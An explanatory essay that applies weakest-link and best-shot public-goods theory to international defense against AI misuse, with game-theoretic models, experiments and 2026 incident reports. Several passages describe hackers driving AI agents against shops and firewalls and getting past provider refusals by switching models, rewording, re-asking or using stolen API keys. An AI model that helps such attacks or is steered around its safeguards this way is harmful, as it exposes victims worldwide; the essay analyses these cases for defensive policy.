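# Weakest links and best shots in the global defense against AI misuse

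## How separate defenses add up to shared protection

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, such as fraud, hacking or work on weapons. A person in one country can use a foreign company's model to harm people almost anywhere, so each country's safety depends partly on precautions that other governments and companies take or neglect. Misuse defense is anything that makes such harm harder to do or less damaging, such as a model's refusal to help, a police investigation or a patch for a security hole. No single authority is in charge of it. Economists have studied how separate contributions combine into protection that many people share. Sometimes the smallest contribution sets the level of protection for everyone, so money should go to the weakest contributor, and sometimes the largest sets it, so money should go to the strongest.

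### A campaign against 1,200 shops

In late September 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision) to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. By mid-October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and had succeeded at more than 100 companies, including the farm-equipment maker Deere, as the Reuters journalist Raphael Satter reported in Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026). The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, and a successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. The campaign used roughly $5,000 of paid model usage, or about $50 per successful break-in and $4 per attempt.

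The campaign was discovered because the hacker carelessly left the control panels for its AI agents open on the public internet. The agents ran on Cairn, a free program that coordinates AI agents toward a set goal. In *Inside Cairn*, Snorre Fagerland (2026) of the security company NorForge traced 14 such panels to what looked like one group, which apparently wanted lasting access to shops' payment systems for later profit. Fagerland found the panels with ordinary commercial search tools for internet-connected machines.

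Several parties' defenses mattered here. The agents appeared to use a mixture of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and Claude Code, the coding tool of the American company Anthropic. Either company could have made the campaign harder by spotting it and closing the accounts, though the hacker might then have relied more on the other. The police could have made an arrest if they had known which country to look in, but the hacker's use of Chinese didn't establish that. The company hosting the panels could have taken them offline. The shops' own security clearly helped, since only about one attempt in twelve had succeeded when Satter's story appeared, although some of the other attacks may still have been running.

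These defenses differ in who benefits from them. If Anthropic closes the hacker's account, a shop in Osaka gains as much as a shop in Ohio, and neither has to pay or even know about it. Economists call something a public good when nobody can keep others from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for anyone else. Closing the account comes close to being a public good, while a shop that tightens its own login page mostly protects itself. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) considered whether this idea helps in thinking about advanced AI more broadly, and looked for lessons in climate change, nuclear safety and global health. For misuse, the idea seems helpful for some defenses and misleading for others, so each needs to be considered separately.

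### Three rules for adding up

An aggregation rule determines how separate contributions combine into the level of protection that everyone enjoys. For a long time, economists assumed that contributions simply add up. A good that works this way is called a summation good. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is the usual example, because a ton less from Brazil does as much for the climate as a ton less from Norway.

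The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1985) wrote a different rule as X = min xᵢ in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to his 1983 paper of the same title. Here X is the amount of the good available to the whole community and xᵢ is member i's contribution. A good that follows this rule is a weakest-link good, because everyone gets only as much as the smallest contribution. In the 1983 paper, Hirshleifer compared it to a chain in which each person is responsible for one link. The chain can bear only as much as its weakest link, so each person has a veto over the total. A low-lying island works the same way if each landowner builds a stretch of the sea wall. Water comes in over the lowest stretch and floods everyone's land, including that of owners who built higher.

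Hirshleifer's other alternative was the best-shot good, whose level equals the largest contribution, or X = max xᵢ. It fits situations where there is a single prize of overwhelming importance to the community and any member's effort might win it. If ten laboratories look for a vaccine and one finds it, the other nine have added nothing to what the public receives. Fagerland's discovery is somewhat similar, because one person searched well and every defender who reads the result now knows how these agents pick targets and what traces they leave.

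The level of shared protection depends on how countries' efforts combine. Suppose three countries put 2, 5 and 9 units of effort into misuse defense. Protection is 16 if it equals the total effort, 2 if it equals the smallest effort, and 9 if it equals the largest. One more unit from any country would raise the total, but only the country at 2 could raise the minimum by adding a unit, and only the country at 9 could raise the maximum.

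| Rule | Protection at 2, 5, 9 | Weakest adds one (3, 5, 9) | Middle adds one (2, 6, 9) | Strongest adds one (2, 5, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 16 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Weakest-link | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Best-shot | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

Suppose three countries put 2, 5 and 9 units of effort into defense. Under summation, an extra unit adds the same protection whichever country makes it, so a sensible donor would fund effort where it costs least. Under the weakest-link rule, only an extra unit from the weakest country adds protection. Ten of the sixteen units already spent add none, because the middle country is 3 above the minimum and the strongest is 7 above it. Under the best-shot rule, the 7 units from the two weaker countries add no protection.

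If protection is a weakest-link good, a donor who gives three units to the weakest country raises everyone's protection from 2 to 5, while giving them to the strongest country leaves it at 2. If protection is a best-shot good, giving the three units to the strongest country raises everyone's protection from 9 to 12, while giving them to the weakest leaves it at 9, because that country only reaches 5.

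Under the weakest-link rule, each gain in shared protection also takes more effort as the gap between countries closes. Once the weakest country reaches 5, it is level with the middle one, so raising everybody's protection to 6 takes two units, one for each of these two countries. Raising both from their starting levels to the strongest country's 9 would take eleven units.

The rules also differ sharply in what happens when a country drops out. If the weakest country stops contributing, best-shot protection stays at 9, summation protection falls from 16 to 14, and weakest-link protection falls to zero. If the strongest country stops instead, best-shot protection falls from 9 to 5. A government that believes the weakest-link rule applies therefore has reason to worry about the least capable member, while one that believes the best-shot rule applies has reason to worry about the strongest.

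Nobody can measure misuse defense in units like these, and a unit does not cost the same in every country. The table also holds contributions fixed. In practice, a country may give little because it expects others to protect it, which economists call free riding, and outside money may lead it to give even less. The example shows only that nobody can say where the next dollar should go without first saying which rule the good follows.

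### Provider, host country and target country

Defense against AI misuse can be weak at the provider, in the host country or in the target country, and how far a weakness spreads depends on where it is. The provider is whoever makes an AI model available, by selling access or publishing it. The host country is where the offender operates from, and the target country is where the victims are.

Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks documented a 2026 case in which all three are visible. They traced a hacker to the Chinese city of Zhuhai. The hacker relied on DeepSeek for automated attacks, steered by an open-source agent program called Hermes, and also tried Western tools through an intermediary service that made the requests harder to trace. OpenAI told the researchers that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules and that it had disabled an account it believes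 belonged to the campaign. The researchers think such controls probably pushed the hacker toward the most permissive model available. They inferred this from the hacker's settings and logs, and price or convenience could also have played a part.

Much of what happened next depended on how the targets had set up their computers. DeepSeek, working through Hermes, searched for computers running two popular automation programs with known security holes and tried to break in. It failed each time because the attack needed a form open to anyone or some other setting that the targets did not have. The hacker did the confirmed damage manually, stealing data from three organizations through a flaw in Citrix network equipment and running commands on 11 machines with another vulnerable program. The victims included a Malaysian government body, which the hacker went back to over several days. Malaysian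 police cannot make an arrest in Zhuhai and depend on Chinese police to do it, even though the automated attacks were aimed mostly at computers in China.

A lax provider endangers everyone, because a misuser can use its model against any target. A country that leaves offenders alone also endangers everyone, because they can attack targets anywhere from there. If three providers guard equally capable models with safeguards of strength 2, 5 and 9, a misuser who is free to choose will go to the one at 2, and the others' stronger safeguards protect nobody from that misuser. If the models differ in capability, though, the provider at 9 may have the best one, and a misuser who needs it can't switch to the provider at 2.

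A poorly defended target mainly endangers itself. If three shops have security levels of 2, 5 and 9, each shop's protection equals its own level, so there is no shared level to compute and none of the three rules applies. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a real case. Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal, or perhaps a small group, used at least two commercial AI services to get into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, devices that guard the edge of a company's network, in over 55 countries. The attackers guessed common passwords on management pages that the owners had left open to the internet with no second login step, and did not exploit any flaw in the firewalls. They gave up on better-defended networks and moved on to easier ones. Owners who had switched on a second login step were safer, but this did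 not protect other owners, and may have left them worse off if the attackers spent the saved time on them. Criminologists call it displacement when offenders move to another target, country or tool.

Some targets give attackers a way into others, so one organization's security can affect the safety of many more. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a break-in at a software supplier through which the attackers took data belonging to about 200 of the supplier's customers. Other intruders stole API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to an AI provider. One attacker used a stolen key to run further attacks for about three weeks, including a break-in at a French retail chain. A politically motivated hacker used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European parties and media outlets. This traffic looked to Anthropic at first like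 that of the paying customers who owned the keys. A customer's carelessness had in effect opened a gap in the provider's defenses, and the victims had never dealt with that customer.

### Safeguards and open-weight models

Much of the disagreement about providers is over what they can still do after releasing a model. Their safeguards against misuse include training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how customers use them, and banning accounts. Anthropic's account of a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic shows these safeguards at work, as well as their limits. A Russian-speaking operator was using Claude to write material for a local radio station. Claude refused a request to name real people as militants, which was meant to get security forces to target them, and the operator switched to quoting anonymous sources. Anthropic removed the account only after a tip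 from an outside investigative group.

Monitoring and bans work only while the model runs on computers that the provider controls. Anyone can download, run and alter the files of an open-weight model. They can use it in private, where the provider cannot monitor or ban them, and someone with modest skill can retrain it until it stops refusing requests. The provider cannot take the files back. DeepSeek publishes open-weight models, but the Zhuhai hacker connected directly to DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have monitored the requests and blocked them. A permissive model can come from a provider that has given up control or from one that has kept control but rarely uses it. Outside pressure can still change a model already in use only if the provider has kept control.

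On the weakest-link view, misusers will find the laxest provider or the most tolerant host country, so its standards limit how well everyone is protected. On the best-shot view, one strong enough defender can find the dangerous flaws first and protect everyone else, even if other defenders lag behind. On the mixed view, different parts of misuse defense follow different rules, and strengthening any one of them stops some attackers and sends others elsewhere.

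## What theory and experiments predict under each rule

The comparison of countries at 2, 5 and 9 units treated each country's effort as fixed. In practice, a country may free ride on a stronger one, or hold back because a weaker one would make extra effort pointless. Economists have worked out which behavior to expect under each rule, and some have paid people to play the games in a laboratory.

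### Who contributes

The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, studied teams of programmers and system administrators whose combined effort keeps a computer system running. His model carries over easily to countries. Country i puts in effort xᵢ at a cost of cᵢ per unit, and protection is worth vᵢ to it. Its expected net gain is

vᵢ · P(F(x)) − cᵢ · xᵢ

F is the aggregation rule, which takes the sum, the smallest or the largest of all the efforts. P converts the result into the probability that the defense holds. A higher result always raises that probability, but each unit raises it by less than the one before.

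A country on its own would add effort until the benefit of the next unit equaled its cost. This is the country's solo level, where vᵢ · P′ = cᵢ and P′ is the rate at which extra effort raises the probability. It is high for a country that has much to lose or can defend itself at low cost.

Under summation, each country wants the total to reach the level it would provide alone, and contributes only what the others leave missing. The country that would provide the most alone contributes everything, because a total that satisfies the others is still too low for it. Varian finds the same outcome under the best-shot rule, where a second, smaller contribution would add nothing.

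Under the weakest-link rule, by contrast, effort above the smallest contribution adds no protection, so no country contributes more than the lowest one, and none can force that country above the level it would choose alone. The country that cares least about protection, or pays most per unit of effort, therefore limits how much every country contributes.

### A country with much to lose and one with little

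Suppose AI misuse threatens country A far more than country B. Protection is worth 20 to A and 2 to B, and a unit of effort costs either of them 1. Let P(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ, so each unit of effort removes about 63% of the remaining risk. The solo level is then the natural logarithm of the value a country places on protection, which gives 3.0 for A and 0.69 for B.

| Case | A's effort | B's effort | Protection | A's net gain | B's net gain |
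|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-shot or summation | 3.0 | 0 | 95% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| Weakest-link, no payments | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | 9.3 | 0.3 |
| Weakest-link, A funds B's effort above 0.69 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 90% | 14.1 | 1.1 |
| Weakest-link, A funds all of B's effort | 2.30 | 2.30 | 90% | 13.4 | 1.8 |

Under the best-shot rule, B does nothing and still gets 95% protection. Under the weakest-link rule, A would be willing to spend more than four times as much as it does, but B stops at 0.69, so A gains nothing by spending more.

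A can do better by paying B to catch up. Each unit of common protection now costs A 2, one for its own effort and one for B's, so A raises the common level until 20 · e⁻ˣ = 2, which gives x = 2.30. A spends 2.30 at home and 1.61 in B, and ends up 4.8 better off than before. Paying B would still help if half the money were lost to waste or corruption. A would then aim for a common level of 1.90, protection would be 85%, and A's net gain would be 12.7.

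The arrangement could fail in two ways. First, untied cash would not work in this model, because extra money changes neither what protection is worth to B nor what effort costs it. B would keep the cash and stay at 0.69. A has to pay for B's effort directly, so it must be able to observe that effort. Second, as the last row of the table shows, once B knows that A will make up any shortfall, B gains by paying nothing. A would still fund the whole amount, since 13.4 is much more than 9.3. The aid therefore brings back the free riding that the pure weakest-link rule had removed.

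The best-shot case also has more than one possible outcome if protection is worth 6 to B instead of 2. B acting alone would then put in 1.79 and reach 83% protection, which would give A a net gain of 16.7 for doing nothing, slightly more than the 16.0 it gets by defending. Either country could therefore end up as the sole defender, with protection at 95% if it is A and 83% if it is B. The order of moves can decide which one defends. If A can publicly commit to doing nothing, B has to step in. To get the most security, Varian advises having the party with less at stake move first, so that it leaves the defense to the other.

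Varian also sketched a duel that adds an attacker, in which protection depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. The outcome depends on each side's cost relative to its stake. If the defender has the lower ratio, the attacker gives up and the defender spends just enough to keep it away. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender must spend up to its limit and the attacker keeps attacking anyway. AI agents that attempt a break-in for $4 lower the attacker's cost, so they could push a defender from the first situation into the second even if its own budget and skills stay the same. The duel has only one defender, so it cannot cover attackers who choose among several.

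### What happens as more countries join

With many countries, the differences between them matter more than their number. Suppose protection is worth 1 to every country, but their costs per unit of effort vary evenly between 0 and 1. Under summation, the lowest-cost defender sets the level, and with the same P as before, protection equals 1 minus that defender's cost. Under the weakest-link rule, protection equals 1 minus the cost of the highest-cost defender. With two countries drawn at random, average protection is 67% under summation and 33% under the weakest-link rule. With nine, it is 90% and 10%, because a larger group is more likely to include both a very low-cost defender and a very high-cost one. Varian shows more generally that systems become more reliable as agents join under summation and less reliable under the weakest-link rule.

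If the countries are identical, the weakest-link problem disappears. If ten countries each value protection at 20 and pay 1 per unit, each would choose 3.0 units under the weakest-link rule, which is also the best level for the group. Protection would be 95%, and it would be the same with two such countries or two hundred. Under summation, the total stays at 3.0 however many countries join, although the best total for ten is 5.3. This shortfall grows with the group, because each new member benefits from the total but the others don't count that benefit when deciding what to spend.

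A worldwide defense against AI misuse would involve nearly 200 governments with very different budgets, police forces and stakes, so Varian's result for unequal agents fits it better than his result for identical ones.

### Matching and trust

The two countries' common level of effort can't settle above B's solo level of 0.69, but it may settle lower. If A expects 0.3 from B, A's best reply is 0.3, and the same is true for B. Every common level from 0 to 0.69 is an equilibrium, meaning that neither country gains by changing its effort alone. That includes zero, which leaves both countries defenseless.

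Hirshleifer expected people to settle at the top of this range, since everyone is better off there, and Varian called it the natural outcome. Their case is strongest when countries move in turn. If A puts in 0.69 where B can see it, B will match it, so A has no reason to start lower. Their case is weaker when all countries choose at once, because a country that puts in more than another wastes the difference.

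In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) tested the simultaneous version. People in groups of 14 to 16 each picked a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking. Each person earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the group's lowest number, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each earned $1.30 if everyone picked 7 and $0.70 if everyone picked 1, but someone who picked 7 while another person picked 1 earned only $0.10. In every group, the lowest number fell to 1 within the first few of ten rounds and stayed there, although hardly anyone had started at 1. Pairs who kept the same partner mostly reached 7.

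Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, attributed the pattern to uncertainty about what the others would do. One nervous person out of fifteen is enough to lower the group's result, and the others then learn that they earn more by being cautious. Greed is a poor explanation, because these players knew the payoffs and had no conflict of interest.

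Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) compared summation, weakest-link and best-shot goods in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, and their results fit the theory much better. When subjects moved in turn, their behavior strongly matched the prediction under all three rules, with the least free riding in the weakest-link game and the most in the best-shot game. When subjects made sealed bids at the same time, they only partly reached the ideal. The two experiments are fairly consistent, since people who can see an earlier move do not have to guess. A government that can't tell whether its neighbors enforce their rules on AI misuse is closer to the position of the subjects who made sealed bids.

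Theory can also explain the gloomy result. *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) starts from goods that are only nearly weakest-link, which have a single equilibrium, and follows that equilibrium as the goods approach the pure case. The limit falls below the top of the range. In one example, with a parameter chosen to simplify the formula, a player with income w would contribute w/2 alone, but each of n players contributes w/(n + 1) in the limiting equilibrium. With an income of 12, a solo player contributes 6, two players contribute 4 each, and eleven contribute 1 each. Varian's reassuring result for identical countries therefore depends on their trusting each other to choose the top of the range.

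Communicating beforehand can raise effort if the messages are specific enough. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, a preliminary draft by Barbieri and Malueg (2011), models players who cannot see each other's costs. Each player reduces their effort because somebody else may have a high cost. Using the paper's formulas with an average cost of one-sixth, on a scale where 1 is the most anybody would want, two players provide 0.67 on average and five provide 0.17. If everyone can report their exact cost beforehand, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and the averages rise to 0.71 and 0.50. If players can announce only whether their situation is broadly favorable, honest reporting is not an equilibrium.

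Formal institutions also seem to help. In *Institution formation in weakest-link games*, Caparrós, Blanco and Finus (2025) let laboratory groups set up institutions that could form and decide only by unanimity. Theory predicted that players would then reach the best outcome. The groups did form institutions and contributed more, but they fell short of that outcome.

### Weaker links and better shots

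Few real goods follow the pure minimum or maximum. Hirshleifer suggested intermediate cases in which each contribution's weight depends on its rank by size. In a weaker-link good, the smallest contribution counts most. If the smallest counts fully, the middle one half and the largest a quarter, then efforts of 2, 5 and 9 add up to 2 + 2.5 + 2.25 = 6.75. One more unit of effort from the weakest country adds 1 to this total, and one more from the strongest adds 0.25. In a better-shot good, the largest contribution counts most and the rest count a little.

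Cornes and Hartley express the whole range of rules in one formula, G = (Σ βⱼgⱼ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where gⱼ is player j's contribution and βⱼ its weight. When ρ is 1, the formula gives a weighted sum. It approaches the smallest contribution as ρ becomes very negative and the largest as ρ becomes very large.

*Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) works through small numerical games in which each of two players can contribute 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit.

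| Units from the two players | Benefit to each, weaker-link | Benefit to each, better-shot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 and 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 and 0 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 2 and 1 | 6.5 | 9 |
| 2 and 2 | 8 | 10 |

When one player has given 1 unit and the other has given none, the next unit in the weaker-link game is worth 1 if the laggard gives it and 0.5 if the leader does. In the better-shot game, the next unit is worth 2 if the laggard gives it and 3 if the leader does.

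Softening the weakest-link rule can bring free riding back. In this weaker-link game, the only equilibria without randomizing have one player contributing 1 unit and the other nothing, for net gains of 1 and 3. Both would be better off contributing 2 units each, with net gains of 4, but then either could cut back to 1 unit and get 4.5. In Arce and Sandler's other weaker-link example, returns diminish more slowly, and both players contributing 2 units is one of seven equilibria. How contributors to a weaker-link good behave therefore also depends on how fast the returns to extra effort diminish.

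Players can do better with a trusted mediator than on their own. Suppose the mediator privately tells each player how much to give, choosing at random among the pairs (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2). A player told to give 1 knows the other was told to give 2, and has no reason to disobey. A player told to give 2 can't tell whether the other was told 1 or 2, and on average gains nothing by disobeying. Each player's expected payoff is 3.67, more than even the free rider gets without the mediator. Arce and Sandler compare this to allies agreeing beforehand that the location of a crisis will decide who leads the response.

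Better-shot goods need fewer contributors, so a small group can provide them for everyone. In the three-player version, total welfare is highest when two players contribute fully and the third gives nothing. Transferring income to the player who provides the good can also make everyone better off. Cornes and Hartley give an example of two players with incomes of 8, where the sole contributor provides 4 and gets a payoff of 16 while the other gets 32. If the contributor instead gives 4 of its income to the other player, that player takes over and provides 6, and their payoffs rise to 24 and 36 respectively.

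Theories disagree about how adding players affects weaker-link goods. In Arce and Sandler's example, a third player makes better equilibria possible, with contributions of 2, 2 and 1. In Cornes and Hartley's analysis of nearly weakest-link goods, more players mean lower contributions and lower payoffs for everyone. Cornes and Hartley's result deserves more weight because it covers a whole family of preferences, while Arce and Sandler's comes from one table of chosen numbers. However, Cornes and Hartley's result holds only for identical players and goods close to the pure weakest-link case.

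Economists also disagree about which rule applies to which goods. Arce and Sandler classify network users' protection against computer viruses as weaker-link and nuclear nonproliferation as better-shot. Barbieri and Malueg treat two countries' efforts to keep advanced weapons from a common enemy as weakest-link, because the enemy will go to the least guarded source. Persuading governments not to build weapons may well depend on one powerful sponsor, while guarding materials depends on every storeroom. These labels fit particular activities better than whole fields of policy as broad as AI misuse.

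### Treaties and penalties

*Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016; published in a journal in 2020) models whether countries could agree to do more. Each country first decides whether to join a treaty. The members then choose the effort that maximizes their joint gain, while each outsider maximizes its own. A treaty is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

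Under the weakest-link rule, identical countries don't need a treaty, since each already wants the level that is best for all. Unequal countries do, but it won't work without payments between them. Any treaty that raises protection has to include the country that would choose the lowest level on its own, and that country would be better off outside. In the example above, A and B would jointly choose 2.40 and reach 91% protection. A's net gain would be 15.8, but B would contribute 2.40 for protection worth 1.8 to it, a loss of 0.6, so it would leave and go back to 0.3. A treaty among strong countries alone would be stable but wouldn't raise protection. Even if ten countries like A signed one, B would still hold protection at 50%.

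With payments, A can give B a little over 0.9, which makes B better off than it would be on its own and leaves A with about 14.9. Caparrós and Finus proved that whenever countries are unequal, payments allow at least one stable treaty that raises protection and leaves everyone better off. Under summation, stable treaties usually stay small because outsiders do less when members do more, whereas under the weakest-link rule outsiders raise their effort along with the members, up to the level they would choose alone.

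A treaty can still fail over who pays the weak country. If only A and B have a treaty, a second strong country identical to A would match their 2.40 in its own interest and enjoy a net gain of 15.8 without paying B anything. By Caparrós and Finus's test, a treaty of all three would fail, because the joint gain of 31.1 is less than the 31.9 needed to match what each could get by leaving. A treaty among one strong country and two like B holds, because protection would drop back to 50% if either weak country left. In general, Caparrós and Finus find that the kinds of inequality that make treaties stable tend to be those where cooperation adds little. One strong country with two weak ones is an exception, since their joint gain rises from 9.9 to 14.8.

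Penalties are the other way to get a reluctant country to act. Varian shows that under summation, it is enough to make the defender with the lowest costs bear the losses that a failure causes the others. Under the weakest-link rule that is generally not enough, and a court has to set a standard of care and charge the losses only to a party that falls below it. If a court set the standard at 2.40 and could make B pay A's losses, B would comply but end up 0.9 worse off than with no court. A sovereign B would therefore never accept the court's authority unless someone paid it to or threatened it with something worse.

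## The case that the weakest protection sets everyone's risk

Paying a reluctant country to defend itself makes sense only if its weakness endangers everyone else. Many people who work on AI policy think such weakness does. They reason the same way about AI companies, since someone who wants to misuse AI can take a request that one provider refuses to a laxer one.

This worry grew in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company offered it only to about 50 organizations, to find and fix flaws in important software. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* (2026) argued that safeguards can work as a strategy only if every model with dangerous capabilities has them, including open-weight models from China. The article also reported that at least one group had already got into Mythos without permission, through one of Anthropic's vendors.

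### Twenty providers

Suppose a misuser sends the same harmful request to twenty providers. Each refuses it 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty refuse is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. If one of the twenty refuses only 10% of the time, the chance falls to 0.99¹⁹ × 0.10, or 8%.

| Refusal rates | Chance that all twenty refuse |
|---|---|
| All twenty at 99% | 82% |
| Nineteen at 99%, one at 10% | 8% |
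| Nineteen at 99.9%, one at 10% | 9.8% |
| Nineteen at 100%, one at 10% | 10% |
| Nineteen at 99%, one at 50% | 41% |

If one of twenty providers blocks only 10% of misuse attempts, a misuser has a 90% chance of getting help even when the other nineteen are perfect. Raising that provider's block rate to 50% reduces the risk far more than making the other nineteen ten times as reliable.

Under the pure weakest-link rule, twenty careful providers would give 99% protection. The figure here is 82% because the misuser gets twenty tries, each with a 1% chance of success. Sending twenty rewordings to a single provider would also result in 82% protection if each had an independent 1% chance of getting through, and 69 would give the misuser even odds. However, a single provider can notice twenty suspicious requests and ban the account, while twenty providers that share no information each see only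 one.

### Where the arithmetic can mislead

Refusals are probably not independent, because a trick that works on one company's model may well work on another's. If exactly the same 1% of requests got past all twenty careful providers, all twenty would refuse the other 99%. This overlap makes little difference once one provider is lax. If the requests that get past the careful providers also get past the lax one, the chance that all twenty refuse rises only from 8% to 10%.

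Differences in ability matter much more. Suppose only three of the twenty have a model that can do what the misuser wants, and all three refuse 99% of the time. The chance of getting no useful help is then 97%, however lax the other seventeen are. If a lax provider's model catches up, that chance drops to about 10%. A weak model with no safeguards is therefore harmless for the hardest tasks only until it improves. Nearly every model can already write a convincing scam email.

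Trying many providers also takes time and risks exposure. Suppose each request to a careful provider carries a 5% chance that the company identifies the misuser and tells the police. A misuser who doesn't know which of the twenty is lax, and tries them in random order, has a 64% chance of reaching it before anyone reports them. A misuser who already knows goes straight to it and avoids this risk. The risk of exposure therefore deters newcomers more than people whose contacts can tell them which provider is lax.

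Neither obstacle applies to a capable open-weight model on the misuser's own computer, where nobody is watching and repeat attempts cost almost nothing. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused the hacking tasks it was given, but testers got past these refusals by asking again a few times.

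### An attacker who needs to win only once

The arithmetic treats refusal rates as fixed. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, instead let both sides choose how hard to fight. The defender must hold all n fronts, while the attacker needs to win only one. Both sides decide at the same time how much to spend on each front, and neither gets its money back. The defender's chance of holding a front is its share of the total spent there, so a defender who outspends the attacker three to one holds that front three times in four. The results at different fronts are independent.

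Holding every front is worth v_D to the defender, and holding all but one is worth nothing. Winning at least one front is worth v_A to the attacker, and further wins add nothing. The defender's expected payoff is

v_D · (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ) − (total spending)

where pᵢ is its chance of holding front i. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, restated the solution and proved that it is the only equilibrium. If v_D is at least n − 1 times v_A, both sides spread their spending evenly, and the defender holds each front with probability v_D / (v_A + v_D). If v_D is lower than that, the defender can expect to gain nothing on average. It then spends nothing at all some of the time, which Clark and Konrad call surrender.

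With twenty fronts, the formulas give these results:

| Defender's stake, as a multiple of the attacker's | Chance that the defender fights | Chance of holding each front if it fights | Overall chance of holding all twenty | Defender's expected payoff, in multiples of v_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 95% | 19% | 0 |
| 19 | 100% | 95% | 36% | 0 |
| 50 | 100% | 98% | 67% | 20 |
| 99 | 100% | 99% | 82% | 65 |

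To match the careful providers' 99%, the defender has to value winning 99 times as much as the attacker does and outspend it 99 to 1 on every front, and it still loses on at least one front 18% of the time. Clark and Konrad found that even with an advantage on every front, the defender's payoff is zero if there are enough fronts.

No front in this game is weaker than the others, and a single defender in charge of all twenty would never leave one at 10%, so the defender's disadvantage comes entirely from the number of fronts. Twenty separate companies are in a worse position, because each pays for its own safeguards but bears only a small part of the harm when they fail.

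Other assumptions make the game too pessimistic about defense. *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) assumes that whoever spends more at a front always wins it. The attacker then strikes either one randomly chosen front or none. With twenty fronts and a defender who cares 99 times as much as the attacker, the attacker stays away about four times in five, and the defender holds every front 90% of the time. If the defender cares only 10 times as much, the chance of holding every front falls to 25%, so having many fronts still hurts the defender.

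The timing in Clark and Konrad's model is also unrealistic, because the attacker must strike every front at once. *A Note on a Comparison of Simultaneous and Sequential Colonel Blotto Games* (2012) let the attacker choose whether to do that or strike the fronts in sequence, and in equilibrium the attacker strikes one at a time. A misuser who tries a second provider only after the first has refused is closer to this sequential attacker.

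Laboratory evidence suggests that people look for a single opening. Kovenock and colleagues had 96 students play an attack-and-defense game with four targets, where a successful defense was worth 200 tokens and a successful attack 40 or 80. Under Clark and Konrad's rule for deciding each front, attackers should have targeted all four, but they did so less than a quarter of the time. More than half the time they targeted one at most. Real misusers may concentrate their attacks even more, because they can often learn which provider is lax, while attackers in the experiment chose targets without seeing how the defender had spread its tokens.

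The most important assumption is that a defender who loses once loses everything. Terrorists have sometimes seen their struggle that way. After the Irish Republican Army failed to kill Margaret Thatcher by bombing her hotel in Brighton, it told the British government, "We only have to be lucky once." *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies* (Arce, Kovenock and Roberson, 2012) quotes this statement and gives the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 as another case. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 was in a bag that an airline in Malta had screened first, so everyone on board depended on that check.

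A released pathogen that spreads around the world would also fit this assumption. Fraud doesn't, because a thousand scams do far more harm than one, and stopping nine hundred of them prevents much of that harm. A lax provider still weakens protection against fraud, but careful providers prevent some of it as long as some scammers are too hurried or too ignorant to switch to the lax one.

### Keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading

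If a single leak is enough to put everyone at risk, it makes sense to limit the number of places a dangerous capability can leak from. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a nonproliferation policy, modeled on the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small rogue states. It relies on deterrence to restrain rival great powers.

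Proponents of this view think attackers have the advantage in the worst cases. A pathogen can spread faster than scientists can develop a cure, and operators of power grids and water plants may leave software unpatched for years or decades. An attacker needs only one overlooked flaw to get into such systems.

Hendrycks and colleagues would start by treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a license naming each chip's recipient, inspectors would check that the chips were still where they were sent, and the chips could report their location and shut down if someone smuggled them abroad. AI companies would guard their model files well enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues don't think companies can realistically keep out the best state spies, and they warn that trying would drive away foreign talent. They want an international ban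 on publishing any model that matches an expert virologist. Models offered to the public through a company's service would need refusal training, filters on requests and answers, identity checks and mandatory government tests. Developers would be presumed partly liable if someone used their model to cause great harm.

These measures work as layers, so an attacker must get past all of them, whereas one weak provider among the twenty is enough. If three layers each stop 90% of attempts and fail independently, only one attempt in a thousand gets through. But publishing a capable model's files removes two of these layers, because people no longer need to steal the model and nobody can enforce its safeguards. The remaining layer, control of chips, helps only if the model needs chips that are hard to get.

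A country that rejects the ban could publish such an AI model for everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that great powers have selfish reasons to cooperate, since none gains if terrorists get these capabilities. They point to the Nunn–Lugar program, through which the United States helped secure nuclear and chemical weapons materials in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed. Varian's model supports this kind of spending, because a country with a lot to lose gains by paying directly for a weaker country's defenses.

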